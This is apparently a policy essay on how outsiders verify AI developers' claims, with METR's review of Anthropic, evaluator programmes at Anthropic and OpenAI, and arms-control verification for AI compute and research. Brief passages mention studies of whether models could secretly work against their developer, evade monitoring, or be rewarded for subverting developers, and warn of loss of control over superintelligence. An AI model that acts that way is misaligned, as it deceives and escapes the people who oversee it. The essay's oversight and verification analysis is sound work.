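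Full access is of little use to an evaluator who can't interpret the evidence or wants to please the developer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Sometimes the evidence is too weak. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey provided little information about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

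A developer may delay an evaluator's report or remove so much from it that readers can't tell how the evaluator reached the verdict. Readers can also misinterpret an accurate report. For example, a journalist may report that a developer is safe when the evaluator found only that it had described one danger fairly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

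According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Some of the scores came from models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR worked only from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected.

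On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The team was not unanimous. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR's estimates were:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
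|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic makes nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and the estimate also depends on METR's assumptions about task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty.

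METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 are that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were and that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Including unreleased models raised METR's figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says Anthropic finished training three of the newer models between July and October. An outsider who could see only released models would have missed the most recent part of the trend.

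METR was less sure what caused the acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. However, one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight because staff answered with an emoji, and because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run to finish.

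### The public and private risk reports

METR also reviewed both the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

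Both versions can be true, since 1.97 is less than 2. In its defense, Anthropic also acknowledged growing doubt in its public report. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that the company had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement. But a reader told only that the figure was below 2 could easily have imagined 1.3. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

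METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but described this as her own reading.

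Checking the public report alone would not have exposed this problem, because the sentence about a factor of 2 was defensible. Finding the problem required someone who had read both versions, and even then the correction came almost three months after the report, when Anthropic had already trained newer models.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's findings. In return, METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

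The assessment includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the omitted items include important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Listing the omissions is better than ordinary selective disclosure because readers know roughly what is missing and that it mattered.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to redact confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for much of Anthropic's safety work, explained further in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that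 worry METR.

The argument about a roadmap has some force, because if one training method explains much of the acceleration, any rival that reads about it can copy it. But the same argument would justify hiding almost anything about how Anthropic builds models, and Anthropic alone decided how far to take it. Its commercial interest and its safety argument both support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one led to them. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish the embarrassing conclusion about the August report.

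### Trusting a verdict without the evidence

Readers who can't see the evidence have to judge how likely the evaluator would have been to give the same verdict if that verdict were wrong. That likelihood depends on whether the developer wanted the verdict.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers are safe. An independent evaluator passes 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones, so a developer that passes has a 90% chance of being safe. Outsiders then come to think there is a 30% chance that the evaluator has grown too close to developers and passes everyone. Their estimate that a passing developer is safe drops to about 72%. But their estimate that a failing one is unsafe stays at 90%, because an evaluator that passes everyone could not have failed it.

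Even readers who doubt METR's independence have good reason to believe its finding that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, because that finding was unwelcome to the company. They need to trust METR more to accept that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It is less clear whether the doubling was unwelcome to Anthropic. It was awkward because the company's chief executive had just called for slower progress, but it came two weeks before a share sale and may have pleased investors.

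METR might also be biased the other way, since people who worry about AI may be quick to find alarming results. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, offers some evidence against this by noting that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also concedes that someone who saw only the public scores could argue that they show a single jump, when Anthropic trained Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate.

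Readers can conclude that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has sped up, but they can't establish with any precision that it has doubled. The 80% figure for AI's share is a guess that readers can't improve on. They have even less evidence for judging METR's statement that it saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement, and METR said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

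McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement is mildly reassuring because he has seen the evidence, but he works for Anthropic, the company under review. A second outside group with the same access would be a much better test of METR's judgement, and Anthropic could allow one without publishing anything more.

### The evaluator programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic agreed to METR's assessment before Altman and Amodei pledged in September to host embedded evaluators, and McCandlish describes the assessment as separate from that pledge. Anthropic announced its evaluator programme on 15 October. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic had recently become more open, according to a person familiar with the talks cited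 in a later Reuters report, which NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the first, evaluators make narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions, which they may challenge in public. In the third, they have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's.

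So far METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models during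 training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those at OpenAI, where Apollo has published the most detail:

| | Anthropic (METR) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Six METR employees | Six from Apollo, plus staff from three other groups |
| **Scope** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Separate questions for each assessor, mostly about misbehaviour and safeguards |
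| **Duration** | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo |
| **Contact with staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Freely with approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| **Redactions** | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
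| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports; what staff say needs confirmation |

Anthropic can redact customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, among other things, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These terms restrict Anthropic more than those for the summer assessment, which let it redact anything that was not public. They might have kept more of METR's evidence in the report, depending on how broadly Anthropic reads "model architecture", which could include estimates of progress in algorithms, for example.

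Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's evaluators must be independent of the company, so they cannot own its shares or take its money. METR accepts no payment from any developer for its assessments. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

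Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo over lunch that her team skipped a safety test. Under OpenAI's rule on conversations, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, perhaps from test records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But evaluators interview staff partly because records are incomplete, and a skipped test may leave no record.

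In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed the month before, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

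OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. He credits the company with good assessors and useful investigations but thinks it has not met Altman's pledge.

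The critics are right about the pledge. An employee who needs permission to talk to most colleagues, can't read their messages and has to leave after four months does not have an ordinary employee's access. The approved list may also deter the people with the most to report, particularly after the dismissals in October.

OpenAI's programme still has value. Apollo will examine specific claims, such as that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and its report must list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI will also give assessors partly trained versions of its models and the computing power to run their own tests. METR had no such chance in its summer assessment of Anthropic. Limited access can be enough to check a specific claim, as long as nobody treats the result as a judgement on the whole company.

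### What evaluators depend on

A developer can influence evaluators without paying them. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units of text by which developers meter the use of their models). METR mostly used Anthropic's free tokens to analyse data and could buy them elsewhere, but only the developer can grant access. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

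Credit-rating agencies had a conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take the business to another agency, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Evaluators of AI systems face a similar conflict because developers choose them. Without threatening anyone, a developer can invite a more agreeable group next time.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't one, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks METR might have to decline to audit Anthropic if it were held to the standards that apply to accountants.

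One member of METR's team in the summer assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR was right to disclose this and to have a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, but a developer that can offer evaluators jobs still has some influence over them, even if nobody intends it.

METR has shown more independence than Gyges' argument would predict. In May it said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still gave it deeper access that summer. In November it criticised the August report as well. Gyges' argument about authority is stronger. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law gives those supervisors access, so a bank can't send them away after a harsh report. METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission, and without it METR could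 criticise Anthropic only from memory.

Developers could make evaluators less dependent on them without waiting for a law. They could grant access for a fixed period and give up the right to end it early, or let an independent body assign evaluators to them. Evaluators could forbid their staff to join a developer for a year after assessing it, although that would make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts. Working for several developers also helps. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it depends less on either, but this means one small organisation handles the secrets of two close rivals.

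### Proving which model produced an output

Cryptography can replace trust in an evaluator for one narrow kind of claim. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing a secret number used in it. A developer could use one to prove which model produced an answer while keeping the weights private.

The developer uses a standard mathematical function to turn its weights into a short fingerprint, which it publishes. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, and nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint. When a customer sends a question, the developer returns the answer with a proof that it came from running weights with that fingerprint on that question. The customer's computer can check the proof without access to the weights.

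Suppose an evaluator finds a model safe in March, and in April the developer starts selling a cheaper version with weaker safeguards under the same name. If the evaluator recorded the fingerprint of the model it tested, customers would discover the switch, because the developer could not produce valid proofs for the new version. The same method could support an assessment like METR's, which relied on benchmark scores from Anthropic's records. Proofs could have confirmed that a particular model gave the answers behind those scores.

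But a proof of this kind shows only that the model is the same one, not that it is safe. METR could not learn from it why Anthropic's progress had sped up. The proof also covers only the calculation the developer includes. If the developer adds a filter or hidden instructions outside that calculation, customers may get different behaviour from the same weights.

Another weakness is that language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a developer could run a test question 100 times and send the evaluator a valid proof for the best answer. To prevent this, the developer and the evaluator have to fix the random numbers before the test. Producing a proof also takes far more computing power than producing an answer, so checking a random sample of answers is more practical than checking them all.

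A proof also cannot reveal a model that the developer never mentions. A company could give every customer a valid proof for its public model while its engineers used a stronger, undisclosed model, with no published fingerprint, to build the next one. To find the undisclosed model, outsiders would need access to the company's staff and records, or some way to check its chips and data centres.

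## Why rival states might accept restraint, and how it could be checked

A government that suspects a rival of hiding an AI model has fewer options than a company's outside evaluator, because the rival has not invited it in and no court can order the rival to open its records. The government can use spies and satellites, or offer to admit foreign inspectors if the rival does the same. States have made such deals about missiles and chemical weapons, but far fewer than would have benefited them.

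### Why arms control is rare

When two rivals both build weapons, each spends a great deal and neither may end up safer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom agree to stop. They argue that inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also learn where a base is vulnerable or how good the state's other weapons are, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off. They think fear of secret cheating explains little by itself, because without this trade-off a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

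In their model, one state could secretly arm while the other watches it. A deal must satisfy a transparency requirement, which means that the watching state is likely enough to detect cheating that cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort soon produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the other state for complying, G is what that state would gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it.

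For security, the deal must also prevent inspectors from learning anything so useful that the watching state would rather attack, or build more weapons itself, than keep the deal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 100, G is 500, k is 10 and λ is 10%. The watching state must then detect at least 33% of secret efforts. Its satellites detect only 20%, so it needs inspectors. But each percentage point of detection also raises the gain from an attack by 1.5, and the deal can outweigh a gain of at most 60, so detection can't safely exceed 40%. Any level between 33% and 40% satisfies both states. If λ were 15%, detection would have to reach 59%, so no deal would be possible. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

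States don't need inspectors if they can see enough from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build a battleship and usually did so in the open.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was harder to reach. It banned American and Soviet missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American radar and stealth technology.

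In the second round, the Americans proposed intrusive inspections at only one production plant. They had devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had concluded that their armed forces opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments signed because they now thought they could prove compliance without revealing much else.

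Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. But they judge how severe the trade-off is largely from what officials said, and officials who dislike a deal for other reasons may cite spying as an excuse. Domestic politics may also matter more than their model allows. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

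### Technologies with civilian and military uses

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, asking how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology. Inspectors have to see more when the uses look alike, and they also learn more about things they did not come to check when the technology is widely used.

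| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses of a technology are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose other military secrets. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so a ban would have required inspections. The Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much about American satellites, and three rounds of talks failed.

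Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in the code, and states will use AI in so many ways that an inspector who read the code could learn much else about the country being inspected. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate the uses of AI that others can observe, rather than who may possess it. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage is done.

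### The Manhattan Trap

States will accept intrusive checks only if they think an unrestrained race would be worse. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to acquire artificial general intelligence before China. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would defeat the aims of the state that started it. Their argument runs as follows:

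1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean for it.
3. A rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its existence, and would attack it or steal its results.
4. An advantage can be decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it.
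5. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower everyone else in their own country. The United States might then lose the democracy it had set out to defend.

Katzke and Futerman take the first two premises from people who favour racing and argue, without defending the premises, that anyone who accepts them should prefer mutual restraint.

Katzke and Futerman describe the result as a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, in which each state does best by matching the other. In their example, each state gets 10 if both are restrained and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints these last two payoffs in reverse order. Read the usual way, it would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival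 will too. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

That conclusion depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. In their example, a state that holds back while its rival races does only slightly worse than it would if both raced, although their first premise implies that it would be at the rival's mercy. The table keeps the payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 2 for racing alone, and replaces the other two with invented numbers.

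| Payoff if only the rival races | Payoff if both race | Needed chance that the rival is restrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% |
| −50 | 1 | 86% |
| −50 | −40 | 56% |

Katzke and Futerman would probably prefer the last row, since they consider a race almost as dangerous as defeat. But even in that row, a state needs much better evidence about its rival than in their example.

They also show how a state that fears superintelligence might still build it. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally terrible, it will build superintelligence. Verification would change this decision only if it lowered the estimated chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

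The argument's premises are also open to doubt. Governments may not see the danger or agree on it. A state that regards AI mainly as a source of economic growth may race without weighing the risk of war or loss of control, in which case the trap will not deter it. A government that wants to dominate others, not just survive, may also accept more risk than Katzke and Futerman assume.

Patell and Guest's doubts suggest that a lead may be valuable without being decisive. It might, for example, give a country much better cyber weapons and faster military research but leave its rival's nuclear missiles intact. The leader would still gain from racing, and the rival would have much less reason to risk a war to stop it. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would probably keep up if progress were gradual. That may be true, but states have often spent heavily on advantages that lasted only a few years.

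A rival would not necessarily respond with force. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were falling behind regularly attacked the leader, but players in a game don't have to live with the consequences. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union did so in 1969, but neither went ahead. An attack on American data centres would be riskier than any of these. But those governments could expect deterrence to protect them even after the other side had the bomb, and under Katzke and Futerman's first premise, a rival could not expect the same.

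The rival might prefer to steal the model. Theft carries less risk of war than an attack, but the leader would then be paying for its rival's progress. Predicting theft requires weaker assumptions than predicting an attack, because a state has reason to steal a model that is merely useful.

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but they think states could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI because it would need enormous data centres. This argument is less convincing now that companies also use enormous data centres to train their most capable models, which they sell to the public. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether its chips are running existing models for customers or training a successor.

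### The Biological Weapons Convention

States have banned weapons based on a technology in the dead zone once before. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

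The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian pharmaceutical work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

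President Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for such weapons in a country that had nuclear ones. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement. The United States gained little trust by giving up its weapons because it had no agreed way to prove that it had done so.

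From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant sites and accept visits to them, and would have provided for investigations of suspected violations. Pharmaceutical companies feared that visitors would learn trade secrets, such as how to grow a valuable strain of bacteria. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger national security and confidential business information. These objections are hard to meet together, because inspectors who see more will catch more cheats but also learn more secrets. Critics suspected that the United States also wanted to protect its own biodefence research.

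Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as the only arms control agreement in the dead zone, and consider it badly flawed because members can't verify compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does include inspections, though companies pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. The chemical industry is just as widespread and also had trade secrets, but armies used chemical weapons for only a few purposes, so inspections threatened fewer military secrets.

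AI is easier to monitor than biology in one respect, since a cluster of thousands of chips needs far more space and electricity than a biological weapons laboratory. But states have a stronger motive to cheat on AI limits. The United States gave up biological weapons when it thought they had little value, while the United States and China both expect a great deal from AI.

### Checking chips and data centres

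Like the INF sensor, the main proposals for verifying AI agreements are meant to confirm compliance without revealing secrets, in this case the model, data or code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A state would have to show that its declared projects were what it claimed, that they accounted for all the work in its known data centres, and that it had no hidden data centres.

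Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip has been running | Chips without the features, or with flaws that a supplier has hidden | Some features are common, but not secure enough against states |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Work that doesn't match what the owner declared | Disguised work, if the analysis is poor | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
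| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Computing that the declared projects don't explain | Work designed to imitate a declared project | Needs research and separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects with few, loyal staff | Largely ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Skilled liars | Largely ready |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and communications | Well-concealed projects | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

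An invented example shows how the power sensors could work. A data centre has 10,000 chips, and its power use over 30 days suggests that they were busy the whole time, or 300,000 chip-days of work. The owner declares projects that used 220,000. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of these projects on computers that both states trust, and confirm the declared figure. That leaves 80,000 chip-days for the owner to explain. The inspectors never need to publish the owner's code, but they need to know how much power the chips use for different kinds of work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

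Baker and colleagues say that each fully developed layer could verify compliance by itself, and that together the layers would cover one another's weaknesses. They found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but nobody has built or tested many of them. The layers may also be less independent than they appear. A government that threatens its engineers' families could weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and would leave foreign spies with fewer sources. Until the technical layers work, verification would rest on these three, which depend most on people being willing to talk.

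### Hardware that both sides can trust

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a device that could bind a chip's owner to a set of rules. It would contain a processor that monitors the AI chip and can restrict what it does. Rival states would use such a device only if neither suspected the other of building in a secret weakness.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If they didn't trust each other enough for that, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different answers. A state could then rely on the device as long as its own processor was sound and nobody could tamper with the enclosure around the processors.

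An international body would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking one finished device in every thousand and testing it thoroughly. If the tests always recognise a compromised device, the chance of catching an attacker depends on how many it has slipped in:

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
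| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling would therefore be fairly good at exposing a plan to train a large model on thousands of compromised chips. It would be nearly useless against an attacker who wants to copy a finished model out of the system, since that may require only one compromised device, according to Aarne and Petrie.

The guarantees also wouldn't cover chips without the device. A state could make such chips secretly, or stockpile ordinary ones before the agreement starts. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors track chips from the factory onwards and that intelligence agencies look for hidden stocks. They think states could set up a basic version fairly quickly, but existing commercial designs are unlikely to be secure enough for rival states, and a version that both sides would trust for years would take much longer.

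### Checking limits on research

Limits on chips may not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get better results from the same computing power. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how states could verify a ban on some of that research. His team has drafted a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, but he leaves open which research to prohibit.

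Research is much easier to hide than a large training run. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips to make about half of the algorithmic improvements in two well-known models. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Still, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need more chips. It would also need skilled people, and he estimates that only tens of thousands have the relevant skills.

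Scher lists 28 ways to detect or discourage banned research. Some, such as whistleblower rewards and interviews, could start soon. For companies that openly declare their work, he favours automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it had found banned research, so foreign inspectors would not see the code. But inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the AI system.

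Inspectors could also look for banned research when it moves from small experiments to large ones. A team might discover a better training method on a few hidden chips and then want to use it on a large cluster that inspectors monitor. If inspectors compared the code for every large training run with methods known before the ban, they could notice the new one. This check would not detect a run in a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. That problem will become harder if AI can do most of the research, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any people who might inform on it.

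Stronger inspection rights could help find secret sites. Scher points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which the other can't refuse. No member has ever used this right. States may also suspect the inspectors themselves, and Coe and Vaynman describe a case where this suspicion was justified. In the 1990s the CIA infiltrated UN inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly to protect himself, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which he no longer had.

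### Promising not to exploit a lead

Verification can show whether a state is keeping to a limit, but a rival may also want to know what the state would do with the capabilities it already has. Patell and Guest discuss two ways the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. Costly signals are actions too burdensome for a state that is only pretending, and foreclosure guarantees take away the country's ability to break the promise.

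A costly signal works only if a deceiver would lose more by sending it than it would gain from the deception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state with peaceful intentions would gain 100 from a rival's lasting trust. A state planning to attack in two years would gain only 60, because the trust would end when it attacked. If earning that trust requires giving up 80, for instance by sharing valuable defensive technology, only the peaceful state will do it.

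The rival can then infer what the state intends today. But the signal is a sunk cost, so it doesn't stop the state from breaking its promise later if its lead grows (the power shift problem) or a new president has different aims (the type shift problem).

Foreclosure guarantees could deal with both problems, because the state would be unable to attack even if its leaders wanted to. For example, it could install hardware that stops its chips from running certain military models unless the rival also consents. Aarne and Petrie discuss using hardware guarantees to protect countries' sovereignty and the balance of power between them. But this works only if a determined government can't remove the hardware from its own chips and the rival believes that the government has no other chips. A state would also hesitate to give up a capability it might need against a third country.

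A state can share technology without opening any military sites, but a foreclosure guarantee gives a rival little assurance unless it can inspect the hardware. The more fully a state limits its own options, the more access it will probably have to give.

### What the United States and China have discussed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, while an American official told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralised international control of it. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* reports that China's statement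 called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

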